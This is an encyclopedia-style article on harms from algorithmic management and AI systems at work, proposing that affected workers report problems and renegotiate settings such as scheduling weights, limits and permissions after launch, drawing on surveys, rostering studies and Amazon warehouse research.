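# Feedback and Renegotiation of AI Systems in Use at Work

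## AI systems at work and the stage after launch

Feedback and renegotiation is a proposed remedy for harms that AI systems cause at work after an employer starts using them. The people a system affects regularly report what it does to them and their work. They are mainly workers and their managers, but also job applicants, patients and customers. The employer then renegotiates the system's settings or uses with them, and cannot decide the outcome alone. A setting is anything someone can change without building a new system, such as a target, threshold, limit or permission.

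### What the systems do

Much of this software does work that supervisors used to do. Scheduling programs forecast how busy a shop will be and fill the shifts. Allocation programs choose which driver gets the next delivery or which technician gets the next repair. Monitoring software logs hours, speed, location and sometimes the tone of phone calls, and scoring software turns the logs into targets, rankings, bonuses and warnings. This is commonly called algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines it as the use of software, with or without AI, to automate all or part of a manager's traditional tasks. A spreadsheet rule that flags anyone who packs fewer than 80 boxes an hour is algorithmic management, but few people would call it AI, and laws written for AI may not cover it.

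Other systems do part of the work itself. An assistant drafts a letter or summarises a patient's notes, and a person decides what to do with the result. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, describes general-purpose agents, by contrast, as systems that plan and act on their own to reach complex goals (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Given a customer's complaint, an agent might look up the order, judge the claim and send the refund. Assistants and agents can also end up managing people. If the refund agent passes every difficult case to a human colleague, it is allocating that colleague's work, and someone has chosen how difficult a case must be before the agent passes it on.

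### How common they are

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely, mostly because researchers have counted different things. The broadest count appears in the OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses: four for instructing workers (such as allocating schedules), seven for monitoring them (such as tracking work speed or fatigue) and four for evaluating them (such as setting targets or sanctioning poor performance). The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one of the 15.

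On that measure, 90% of the American firms had adopted algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The countries differed even more in how many tools their firms used. Over three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while most Japanese firms that used any had only one type. European firms used software to instruct workers (69%) and monitor them (67%) much more often than to evaluate them (35%). Across all six countries, tools for rewarding good performance (23%) were more common than tools for punishing bad performance (14%).

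The OECD researchers attribute the high totals to their broad definition, which includes software that collects data on workers without processing it. An electronic time clock would qualify. The figures therefore show how many firms use some software in a manager's role, but give little indication of how much that software decides.

A Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, a European Commission opinion poll, produced a lower figure for a different population. It covered small and medium-sized enterprises and "mid-caps", the next size up, but not the largest employers. Europe-Data.com's *Close to two thirds of European SMEs already use or plan to use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of companies answered that they "already use" AI or algorithmic management, which the survey counted together, and 21% that they "plan to do so in the coming years". The Commission's definition, quoted in EUbusiness'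 *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), covers digital systems that help managers organise the workforce or support their decisions about tasks, schedules, performance or staffing, including systems that only make recommendations. Yet the most common use was customer service, at 47%, which need not involve managing anyone.

Monitoring performance and productivity came second at 36%, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling came third at 30%. News accounts differ on what these are percentages of. EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed, whereas The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents it as a share of those already using the tools. The second reading is more likely, since a company without the tools has no current use to name. On that reading, only about 15% of all the companies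 polled would be monitoring performance this way.

Nine in ten companies told the pollsters that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because a manager counts as taking the decision even if she accepts a recommended roster without checking it against what she knows of her staff.

Two European surveys measure the use of AI that workers take up themselves, rather than software that directs them. In October 2025 the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reported that 30% of EU workers used AI tools at work. A year later the European Central Bank found that 44% of employed respondents in the euro area used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). The surveys covered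 different countries and used different questions, so the gap between their results is a poor measure of growth.

The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, with over 36,600 interviews in 35 countries, is a better source for the latter. *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working life, counts workers who say that a computer program does a given management task to a large extent or to some extent. Workers can report only the software they notice, so this method misses scores that nobody shows them, whereas employer surveys may count tools that a firm owns but hardly uses. Software is hard to miss for people who work through online platforms. In another survey, summarised in WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters of them reported constant time tracking, two-thirds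 reported monitoring of their communications and half reported surveillance of their screens.

### The main kinds of harm

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, by the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), sets out the harms that most concern researchers. Constant measurement of output can speed up work and add to stress. Managers may expect more from staff because AI supposedly makes staff more efficient, while staff spend hours checking and correcting its output. Automated assessments can repeat past discrimination, weaken professional judgement and give employers new ways to deter union activity. As evidence of strain, Aloisi and De Stefano cite European survey research that links algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion and with conflict between work and family. This is a correlation, and stressful workplaces may be more likely to buy monitoring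 software.

Managers see some of these problems too. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers using the tools said their own decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had observed at least one problem. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), an inability to follow the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' physical and mental health (27%).

Most of these harms can occur without a malfunction. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Such a system is working as its owner intended, and any fault lies in the goals the owner gave it.

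### The life of a system, from purpose to retirement

People can act on such harms at several points in a system's life. Bierbrier and Jetha (2026), in *Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle*, divide that life into seven stages and ask what would protect workers at each. Their employer, the Canadian research institute the Institute for Work & Health, gives the practical detail in *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026). To illustrate the stages, this section uses a hypothetical warehouse that wants software to tell its pickers which item to fetch next and how fast.

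The first stage is to define the system's purpose. If the only goal is more orders per hour, the pace may exceed what workers can physically sustain, so Bierbrier and Jetha recommend assessing the likely impact and including the pickers in the design process. For the data in the second stage, they want records from the actual site, injury reports and records of exposure to hazards, because a system trained on data from a limited group of workers may treat others badly. In the third stage, developers train the system, and safety specialists and workers look for unsafe or biased behaviour. The fourth stage is testing, in which workers from across the organisation report errors and whether those errors affect some groups more than others. Testers also put the system through situations where a mistake could hurt someone.

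In the fifth stage, deployment, the software directs real shifts, and the pickers should know why it is there, how it produces its instructions and where to take a complaint. Bierbrier and Jetha also ask that the system be flexible enough to take in workers' feedback. During the sixth stage, monitoring, someone watches for falling performance and new hazards, and reviews incident reports to see whether the software contributed. Finally, the warehouse may retire the system because it endangers people, does not raise productivity or a better one is available. Staff then need training for whatever replaces it, and the employer has to archive or destroy the data and keep a record of how the system worked.

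Bierbrier and Jetha assembled this framework from existing literature and have not tested it in a workplace. Bierbrier also says that particular kinds of AI still need their own advice. In the sixth stage, the Institute for Work & Health assigns monitoring to safety professionals, the organisation's leaders or an oversight committee. Workers take part in design, training and testing, and at deployment they learn how to voice concerns, but nobody is assigned to ask them periodically how things are going, a gap that regular feedback would fill.

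The later stages also deserve close attention because many employers buy their systems. The company that supplies the software (the vendor) may have gathered the data, trained the model and run most of the tests before the employer that puts it to use (the deployer) signs a contract. In that case, the pickers first encounter the system at about stage five.

Bengio and colleagues use a coarser scheme with three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. In the operation and monitoring stage, a system performs tasks in its live environment while people observe, assess and correct its behaviour. This stage also includes repairs, updates and support. Bengio and colleagues wrote the definition for AI agents, but it fits a shift scheduler just as well. Feedback and renegotiation would be part of how people observe, assess and correct the system.

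They do not treat the three stages as strictly separate. Agents take many steps in varied settings with little supervision, which blurs the boundaries between stages, and tests before launch are a weak guide to how an agent will behave in use. An agent that retains information between sessions may also stop behaving like the one its owner approved. They therefore want continuous monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on its reports. This monitoring is mostly technical and compares behaviour with a baseline. It could show that the warehouse software still assigns items exactly as it did in testing, but miss that the pickers have stopped taking their breaks.

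### Where the idea comes from

Workers began claiming a say over computer systems in Scandinavia in the early 1970s. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union ran a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center, in which union members studied the planning and control systems at their own plants and worked out what they wanted from them. Local agreements followed, and in 1975 the national confederations of unions and employers signed a general agreement on computer-based systems. The agreement gave employees the right to information about these systems in language they could understand, and let them elect a representative on the subject, called a "data shop steward". Swedish and Danish unions ran similar projects later in the decade.

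The main concern then was the introduction of new systems, which unions wanted to help shape before management had settled everything. In *There's No Place Like Home* (1991), the system design researchers Austin Henderson, an American, and Morten Kyng, a Dane, argued for "continuing design in use" after a system is introduced. People would need to keep designing a system while they used it, because work changes, designers cannot foresee every situation, and one product goes to many different workplaces. Users might choose among options the designers had foreseen, build new behaviour out of existing pieces, or alter the program itself.

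Henderson and Kyng were thinking mainly of people who adapt their own tools. A warehouse picker cannot adjust the software that sets her pace, and her employer may have good reasons for that. To get the pace changed, she has to persuade or bargain with whoever controls the software, which makes the older Scandinavian tradition relevant again. The current proposal combines the two approaches by applying 1970s-style bargaining to a system already in use and repeating it for as long as the system runs.

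### The proposal as five premises

Feedback and renegotiation can work as a remedy in a given workplace only if five conditions are all met.

1. **Design misses harms.** Some harms get past even careful design and testing and show themselves only in use. If good preparation could catch nearly all of them, the effort would be better spent before launch.

2. **Affected people can report them.** Workers and others notice the harm, connect it with the system and can tell someone without paying for it. An applicant whom a program has screened out may never learn that there was a program.

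3. **The system can be changed.** The harm has to depend on something that is still adjustable. Bengio and colleagues warn that basic design decisions lock in early, and that with agents the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink considerably after deployment.

4. **Someone can secure the change.** A good report achieves nothing if the employer is free to ignore it, or if only a distant vendor can alter the software. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey consult workers or their representatives about these tools, but an employer can consult and then do as it likes.

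5. **The change reduces harm at acceptable cost.** A slower picking rate may spare people's backs, or it may lead the warehouse to lengthen shifts. The negotiation itself also takes time and money, from workers as well as from the employer.

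## What a specification contains and what can be changed while the system runs

A system's specification states in full what the system should pursue, what data it uses, what limits it works within, what it is used for and what role people have. Only some parts of the specification are settings, which someone can change without rebuilding the system. The third premise therefore holds only for harms that depend on a setting, and only where someone who wants to change that setting has access to it.

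Engineers often use "specification" more narrowly. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) define it in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* as a description of the system's environment, its sensors and actuators (the parts that take in information and act on the world), its internal model and its objective function (the formula for its goal). They argue for a wider "sociotechnical specification" that also states whom the system should serve, what it is for, and how people will evaluate it and hold it to account. The wider sense matters at work because an employer can change how software affects staff without changing its code. For example, a manager who starts using a scheduling program's lateness records in dismissals has changed its specification in this wider sense.

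### The parts of a specification

The table lists the parts of a specification for an invented shop that buys software to write its weekly staff schedule. The right-hand column shows who typically controls each part, though this varies with the product and the contract.

| Part | In the shop | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cover opening hours cheaply without wearing staff out | The employer, within what the product can pursue |
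| Proxy measures | Labour cost in euros; number of short-notice changes | The vendor, which decides what the software can count |
| Weights | How many euros one short-notice change counts for | The vendor sets a default; head office may be able to alter it |
| Thresholds | A change is "short notice" if it comes less than 7 days ahead | Head office, sometimes the shop manager |
| Hard limits | Nobody works more than six days in a row | The employer, or the vendor if a new limit needs new code |
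| Data | Past sales, contracts, staff availability | The employer supplies records; the vendor decides which ones count |
| Permitted uses | Scheduling, but not discipline | The employer |
| Human role | The shop manager can correct each schedule before it goes out | The employer on paper, the shop manager in practice |

With the same staff and tasks, the choice of goal can determine whether customers wait or workers are overloaded. *Design a Win-Win Strategy That Is Fair to Both Service Providers* (Trabelsi, Xu and Kraus, 2024) studies remote operators who help self-driving cars out of difficult situations. One goal is to shorten the longest wait relative to the length of the task, and another is to lighten the busiest operator's load. Under either goal, a hard limit forbids the software from rejecting a request.

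They prove that if each operator needs the same average time for every kind of task, the assignment that is best for the busiest operator is also best for the waiting passengers, so switching from the passengers' goal to the operators' goal would not make the passengers worse off. The guarantee weakens quickly when an operator's task times differ. If an operator's slowest kind of task takes twice as long as the quickest, and the busiest operator is occupied half the time, their formula guarantees only that the longest wait is at most 12 times the best achievable one. In simulations, methods that started from the operators' goal performed well, so the actual conflict between the two goals may be much smaller.

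Software can rarely measure a goal directly, so designers need proxies. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that a Swedish group developed from interviews and workshops with companies and public agencies. It recommends writing down the intended outcomes, the proxies that a team can measure early, and the safety, legal and ethical limits before building anything. It treats the thresholds for success as provisional, because only real use can show whether the system delivers what its owners wanted.

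The specification of an assistant or agent has three further parts. For the refund agent from the previous section, the instructions are the text that sets out how to judge a complaint. Its tool permissions determine which other systems it can use, for example to look up orders and pay out up to €100. Its degree of autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval.

Written instructions limit an agent less reliably than permissions do. An agent told in writing never to refund more than €100 may still try, but a payment system that rejects larger refunds will stop it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts on several of Anthropic's Claude models and found that some models added explanations even when told to return only code. An employer that promises staff a limit on what an agent can do should therefore set that limit in the agent's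 permissions.

### What a weight decides

Many scheduling programs give each possible schedule a score that adds up everything undesirable about it, and then choose the lowest. Suppose the shop's program uses this formula:

score = labour cost + *w* × (short-notice changes + closing shifts followed by opening shifts)

The weight *w* is the number of euros added to a schedule's score each time someone works a closing shift and then the opening shift the next morning, and for each short-notice change. Schedule A costs €10,000 in labour and contains 17 of these events. Schedule B costs €10,300 and contains 5.

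If *w* is 10, A scores 10,170 and B scores 10,350, so the program picks A. If *w* is 40, A scores 10,680 and B scores 10,500, so it picks B. The two are level when

10,000 + 17*w* = 10,300 + 5*w*, so 12*w* = 300 and *w* = 25.

Schedule B costs the shop €300 more and spares the staff 12 events, or €25 per event. Anyone who sets *w* below 25 has decided that sparing a worker a short night is not worth €25 to the shop. That is a judgement about whose burden counts and how much, and sales data cannot show whether it is right, because the shop bears the €300 and the staff bear the 12 events.

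The example also shows that a concession can have no effect. If the employer agrees to raise *w* from 5 to 20, the shop still gets schedule A. A real program chooses among far more than two schedules, but its choice still changes only when the weight crosses certain values, so staff representatives need to see the schedules a new weight would produce as well as the weight itself.

The other parts of the formula matter as much as the weight. Suppose the shop starts counting changes made less than 14 days ahead, instead of 7, and A's total rises from 17 events to 29 while B's stays at 5. B then wins at any *w* above 12.50, although the weight itself has not changed. If the employer agreed to pay staff €30 for each event, that money would be part of the labour cost, and B would win even with *w* at zero. Since the formula counts only the total, all five events in schedule B could fall on the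 same person. To prevent that, the score would need another term for how evenly the events are spread among staff.

### Who chooses the weights in practice

The water utility in Suita, Japan, has used a scheduling program of this kind for a team of 14 people since May 2026. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes the program's 13 weighted terms. A day with one manager instead of the preferred two adds 1 point. Each day of difference between the most and the fewest Saturdays anyone has off in a month adds 120,000 points. The developers repeatedly tested different figures, consulted the employee who prepares the schedules, and kept the figures whose results operational staff found acceptable.

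That employee knew the work rules well, but was speaking for 14 people with different lives. The program reads a file of the days off that staff have requested, but its limits and score don't use the file, so the requests don't affect the draft. Approved leave does count, because the office enters it as a fixed absence. Staff can still ask for corrections when they review the draft.

Who sets the priorities varies between studies. In *Quantum Annealing for Staff Scheduling in Educational Environments* (2025), which assigns school staff to sites, the weights reflect the priorities of the school's management, even though one of the three terms is the staff's own site preferences. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (2026) instead surveyed the students and lecturers affected. Each group separately ranked the aims of a university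 timetable and scored each aim from zero to ten. Respondents then chose between pairs of concrete timetables, which tested whether their scores matched their actual preferences. An employer could copy this method but would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's average.

The timetabling team also divided each score by the typical size of the quantity it applied to. Without that step, staff can learn little about the program's priorities from the weights alone. A weight of 500 on a quantity that runs into the hundreds can matter more than a weight of 10,000 on one that is usually zero or one.

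The effect of a new weight can be hard to predict, even for people who understand the formula. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) reports a test on one artificial hospital. New weights changed the schedules materially, but some components did not move steadily in one direction, partly because the terms interact and partly because one run hit its time limit. One case cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason to test a proposed weight on past weeks before anyone signs an agreement about it.

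### Weights and hard limits

If short nights are given a weight, a large enough saving can always justify one more. A hard limit prevents this. If the shop capped short nights at five a week, the program would have to choose schedule B, even if it cost €50,000.

The rules of a research contest in nurse scheduling include both penalties and prohibitions. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets a penalty of 10 points for giving a nurse a shift they asked to avoid and 30 points for each nurse missing from the ideal number on a shift, so three refused requests count as much as one missing nurse. The rules can also forbid certain successions of shifts, such as an early shift the day after a late one. An event that costs *w* euros in the invented shop can therefore be ruled out in a hospital with a different specification.

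Hard limits suit conditions that nobody should trade away. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that assigns car-industry workers to metal-processing machines. Managers can adjust how much weight it gives to a worker's preference, experience and "resilience", a score that is higher when the task strains the worker less. Medical clearance is a hard limit, so the program cannot assign workers to a machine they are medically unfit to operate, however experienced they are.

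But hard limits can conflict. The Suita program must put at least six people on duty every weekday and exactly six on weekends and holidays, with two of them at a branch office. In one test, Kobayashi and colleagues moved the monthly staff meeting from the third Thursday to the third Monday, and no schedule could meet all the limits. The program then relaxed the rule on weekly days off and kept the rest. In one September week, five people got one day off instead of two.

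Changing the weights could not have fixed that schedule. The program already added a billion points for every missing day off, while the next-largest weight was 400,000. To fix it, the office would have had to move the meeting, accept fewer people on duty or find more staff. When an employer says the software will not allow more days off, the cause may be a limit the employer chose, such as how many people must be on duty.

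### Four kinds of change

**Retuning** means changing a weight, threshold or limit, and is usually the easiest and quickest change to make. The Suita program calculated a 245-day schedule in about three minutes on one personal computer, so its users could compare several weights in an afternoon. Agreeing on a value and checking the results take up most of the time. Anyone with a record of the old value can restore it. Some parts of a formula cannot be retuned. In Suita, a developer has to modify the model to turn a preference into a hard limit, because the program has no switch for it.

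**Retraining** is needed to change behaviour that a model has learned. Nasuta and colleagues compared methods that work out each assignment afresh with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Reinforcement learning can need a lot of computation for training but little once it is running. The other methods can apply a new weight to their next decision, but a program that learned under the old weights will usually need new training. The developer then has to test it again, since retraining can change other behaviour unintentionally. Retraining can be reversed only if someone has kept the old version.

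**Restricting use** takes some tasks or powers away from the software without changing the software itself. The refund agent might draft refunds but no longer send them. An administrator can withdraw a permission in minutes, though the employer then has to pay someone to do the work. The administrator can restore the permission just as easily, so staff need a way to find out if that happens. Restrictions on people are harder to verify. A rule that managers must not use scheduling data in disciplinary cases changes nothing in the software, and only the managers may know whether they follow it.

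**Withdrawal** ends the system's use. An employer can order it at once, but how disruptive this is depends on whether anything can replace the system. The employee who prepares Suita's schedules estimates that each one took 12 to 18 hours by hand and takes two to three with the program. The manual method also relied on an experienced person who knew all the rules. As such people leave, returning to manual scheduling becomes harder, so an employer that wants withdrawal to remain a realistic option has to preserve some of the old skills.

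None of these changes reverses earlier decisions. A worker dismissed because of a faulty score stays dismissed until someone reopens the case.

### When the vendor changes the system

The people closest to a problem often have the least control over the settings. A shop manager who hears about short nights may be able to correct one week's schedule but not to change *w*. Head office may be able to change *w*, but only the vendor can add a new term to the formula. When a system is built on a large language model, another company is often involved, because the vendor rents the model from an AI company and reaches it over the internet.

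The provider can change several parts of the system while the employer is using it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list the model itself, the hidden instructions that accompany each request, the filters that block some answers, the tools the model can use, and the rules for choosing which model handles each request. They call a change silent if it materially affects the system's behaviour and the provider does not disclose it.

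One study checked the public documents of nine companies that offer AI models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version. Only two published a full list of which version each general name currently refers to. Customers of the Chinese company DeepSeek who used the name "deepseek-chat" received ten successive documented releases over nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. One researcher did the scoring and another audited the evidence. The results concern disclosure, so they do not show how often unannounced changes happen or how much harm they do.

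The effects on a customer can be large. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, although the version had not changed. In their own trial, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but the same prompt also gave varying results on repeated runs, so the failure may have been due to chance.

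Such updates can undermine an agreement without anyone breaking it. For example, an employer and its works council, the body employees elect to represent them, might agree on instructions for an assistant that summarises job applications, including how it should describe career breaks. After an update, the same instructions may produce less favourable summaries, leaving applicants worse off.

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write down the behaviour they require, test it separately for each kind of risk, and block any update that fails. Separate tests matter because the average score can improve while results on the most important task get worse. For the job-application assistant, one test could use pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that providers rarely disclose enough for a deployer to tell why behaviour changed.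 A deployer also cannot block an update that the provider has already applied without changing the model's name, so the tests can only detect that change afterwards.

Keeping a fixed model version helps only until the provider retires it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public software projects that had to replace models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. In a hand-checked sample of these late changes, only 40% were repairs to a running service, so not all of the projects had broken. A few failures were hard to notice. For example, one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared.

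The more deeply a project relied on the old model, the more work it took to replace. Projects that only sent it written prompts typically added six lines of code. Those that had trained it further on their own data added nearly 700, because that training did not carry over to the replacement. Changes were late less often when notice was longer. Where Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days, 89% of the changes were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. That service also required more rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead. Employers differ from public software projects, but the pattern suggests that a purchasing contract should require long notice of retirements, to allow time to repeat the tests and, if necessary, the negotiation.

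### Keeping a record of changes

If nobody records the settings, staff cannot tell whether an employer has kept an agreement, and nobody can trace a new harm to the change that caused it. Two older proposals shaped current thinking about such records.

Dobbe and colleagues explain why a specification should stay open to revision. They borrow the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang for a choice between options that matter about equally but have no common measure, so that neither is better and they are not simply equal. The choice between the €300 and the 12 short nights in the shop example is plausibly a hard one. A value for *w* puts both on one scale, but mathematics cannot determine that value. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that developers should give the people affected ways to object throughout the system's life, and should keep the option of not building it if the objections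 persist. They also distinguish "exit", the ability to stop using a system, from "voice", the ability to get proposals considered. An employee can usually escape a scheduling program only by quitting, so voice matters more to employees than to most consumers. The framework is conceptual, and Dobbe and colleagues report no workplace trial of it.

The second proposal was a document called a Reward Report. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) introduced it as a document for designers to write before launch, alongside the existing "model cards" and "datasheets" that describe a model and its data. Later that year, in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers keep updating it. They argued that even a series of model cards would leave out why the designers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expected of it, and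 what evidence would count against those assumptions.

A Reward Report has six parts: basic details, the purpose of the system, its relations with the people and institutions around it, its technical construction, its evaluation and its maintenance. The maintenance part has a timetable for revisiting the report, a list of events that trigger an earlier review and a log of what changed and why. One suggested trigger is when a group of affected people with the power to demand an audit does so. In the shop, a log entry might record that head office raised *w* from 10 to 30 on 1 March after complaints about short nights, and will compare the schedules in June.

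Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022, to prepare an example report for it. The report raised questions such as which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. The examples show that people can fill in such a report, but they don't show that it benefits anyone affected by a system.

Later proposals include the same elements, often to help regulators and courts. The documentation templates in *TechOps* (2025), written for the EU's AI Act, cover prohibited uses, ways for people to override the system, and model updates. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that public agencies keep a file for each AI system, containing a log of changes and the names of the people who can authorise them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes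 questions about how a company preserves the state of a hiring system before and after a substantial modification, and how it logs an employer's decision to suspend the system. Some works agreements, which are binding contracts between employers and works councils, now require a fact sheet for each system.

Any such log can miss two kinds of change. *RAD-AI* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI software, points out that a system's behaviour can change because its data change, with no edit to the code. The log will also miss changes by an outside provider unless the provider reports them. Abraham and Bucknall would require providers to disclose, within a fixed period, every change to components such as hidden instructions, filters and tool access, and to repeat their safety tests after a large shift in what a model can do. Their thresholds for a large shift are only illustrative, and they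 concede that providers could learn to do well on the chosen tests while behaviour changes elsewhere.

### Harms that no setting removes

Retuning cannot fix some harms because the software has no term for them. The invented shop's formula contains nothing about childcare, so no value of *w* will protect a parent who has to collect a child at five. Someone first has to add the information and a rule that uses it. Collecting the information is not enough, as the unused requests in Suita show. This kind of harm can be fixed, but often only by the vendor, and the fix gives the employer more personal data.

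Other harms come from collecting data. Nasuta and colleagues obtain their "resilience" scores from wearable sensors that track signals such as heart rate and temperature, with the aim of sparing workers tasks that exhaust them. If a worker objects to her employer reading her heart rate, it does not help for managers to set the weight on that score to zero, because the employer would still be collecting the data and would have to stop.

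Changing the settings also cannot fix problems caused by a shortage of staff or time. It can only move the burden from one person to another, or from workers to customers. The five missing days off in the Suita test are one example. Another is a warehouse with too few pickers for its orders, however the software divides the work.

Finally, a system can have effects that it does not represent. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of Los Gatos, a Californian town where navigation apps sent so many drivers along a shortcut that its roads became congested. They think designers can never include all such effects in the formula, because that would require observing and predicting too much of the world. Similar effects can arise across employers. If several shops in a town use software that calls in part-time staff at short notice, people with two jobs may be unable to keep both, and no single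 shop could solve the problem by changing its settings.

The third premise therefore holds for harms caused by a weight, threshold, limit or permission that the employer can change. For other harms, changing the system means rebuilding it, collecting less data, hiring more people or ending one of its uses.

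## Why some harms appear only after launch

The first premise is that design misses harms. Testing it requires a definition of a missed harm, because employers sometimes launch a system knowing that it will leave somebody worse off.

### Missed harms and accepted harms

Some harms are unforeseeable, meaning that nobody, including the people affected, could reasonably have predicted them. Others are unasked, meaning that the people affected would have predicted them if anyone had asked. The rest are accepted rather than missed, because someone predicted them and the employer went ahead anyway.

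The invented shop from the previous section provides an example of each. The short nights are an accepted harm if head office sees them in the cheaper schedule and chooses it anyway. The clash with childcare is an unasked harm if nobody consulted the parents on the staff, who could have predicted it. The trouble for people with two jobs arises only once several shops use similar software, so it may have been unforeseeable to each shop when it signed its contract.

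An employer can prevent the harms it failed to ask about by asking sooner, but someone has to watch the system in use to find harms that no one could have foreseen. If the employer knew about a harm and accepted it, more information may change little. The people affected then need enough influence to make the employer weigh the harm differently.

In real cases, it is harder to tell harms the employer accepted from harms nobody foresaw. Almost any harm looks predictable afterwards, and an employer that accepted one has a motive to call it a surprise. People may also foresee a kind of harm without knowing where it will occur or how bad it will be. An unforeseen harm can also become an accepted one, if complaints about it reach the employer and nothing changes.

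### Measures that distort the work

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Amazon's American warehouses. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research that began in 2020. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 states. All had started in the lowest-ranked job and none was a manager.

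Workers log in by scanning their badges, then scan items, shelves and containers. The system uses the time between scans to calculate a rate in items per hour. According to the online discussions, new pickers had to manage over 200 an hour, and the figure rose to 420 in peak season. A few minutes without a scan count as "time off task", which the worker may have to explain to a manager. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

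Scans per hour are a proxy for useful work, but workers described several ways in which the rate fails to reflect it. A popcorn machine takes longer to fetch than a chocolate bar, but each counts as one item. One interviewee said that a 15-minute break counted against the rate, so people worked faster afterwards to make up for it. The same person said a manager could treat 99.6% of the target as underperformance unless there was a good excuse.

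Amazon may have missed some of these harms at first, but probably not for long. Two interviewees said that the company regularly surveys its staff on whether their manager treats them "more like a number than a person", so it has evidently heard the complaint.

Call centres use less tangible proxies. Scroll.in describes software that scores Bahala, a call-centre worker in the Philippines, on his tone, pitch, positive language and interruptions, the mood of the call, how long he keeps callers on hold and how quickly he resolves the problem. A manager sometimes checks the result. Bahala has learned to steer customers towards saying words that score well, such as "yes", "perfect" and "great".

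This is one man's account, but it illustrates why a test before launch can mislead. Suppose a vendor tests such software on old recordings and finds that callers who say "great" are usually satisfied. The agents on those recordings had no reason to coax callers into saying it. Once agents' scores depend on the word, they start coaxing callers to say it, and it becomes a poorer sign of satisfaction. The vendor's test missed this change because, although it was accurate for the workplace as it was, the agents were not yet working with the software.

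### Work that leaves no record

Designers see a job largely through its data, but parts of most jobs produce no data. Amazon workers distinguish "direct" tasks such as picking and packing, which the system tracks through scans, from "indirect" ones such as restocking workstations or clearing empty containers. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who trained new colleagues, had to enter a special code by hand because the record would otherwise have shown them doing nothing.

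Any trainer could have told the designers that teaching involves little scanning. Somebody at Amazon evidently knew this, since the code exists, but it protects workers only when someone remembers to enter it for them. *AI and Job Quality*, a study by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a similar problem in performance evaluation. Automated assessments often missed the context of the work, which made the results more arbitrary, although managers had probably wanted more rigour.

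Managers can supply context that the system's records lack, so the harm depends on the manager. At Amazon, managers decide whether a gap in the scans was the worker's fault. The system wrongly recorded one interviewee as taking an hour's break. The interviewee avoided trouble thanks to a good relationship with management, but thought that others might not. Two workers with identical records can therefore be treated differently, and testing the software alone would not reveal this.

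For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who traced the harms of such systems to workplace culture, business models and managers. An assessment of the technology alone would miss these causes. But they existed before the software, so an employer that knows how its managers behave can partly anticipate how they will use a new score.

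### Workers adapt to the system

Amazon's workers have developed what they call tricks. A picker whose next items are too far apart logs out for five minutes so the system gives the route to someone else. Another prints the barcodes for a set of items and shelves, then scans them in one place instead of walking to each. Someone shelving ten copies of a book scans the book and the shelf ten times in a row, then puts all ten away at once. Workers sometimes scan an item at a neighbour's station to cover that person's break.

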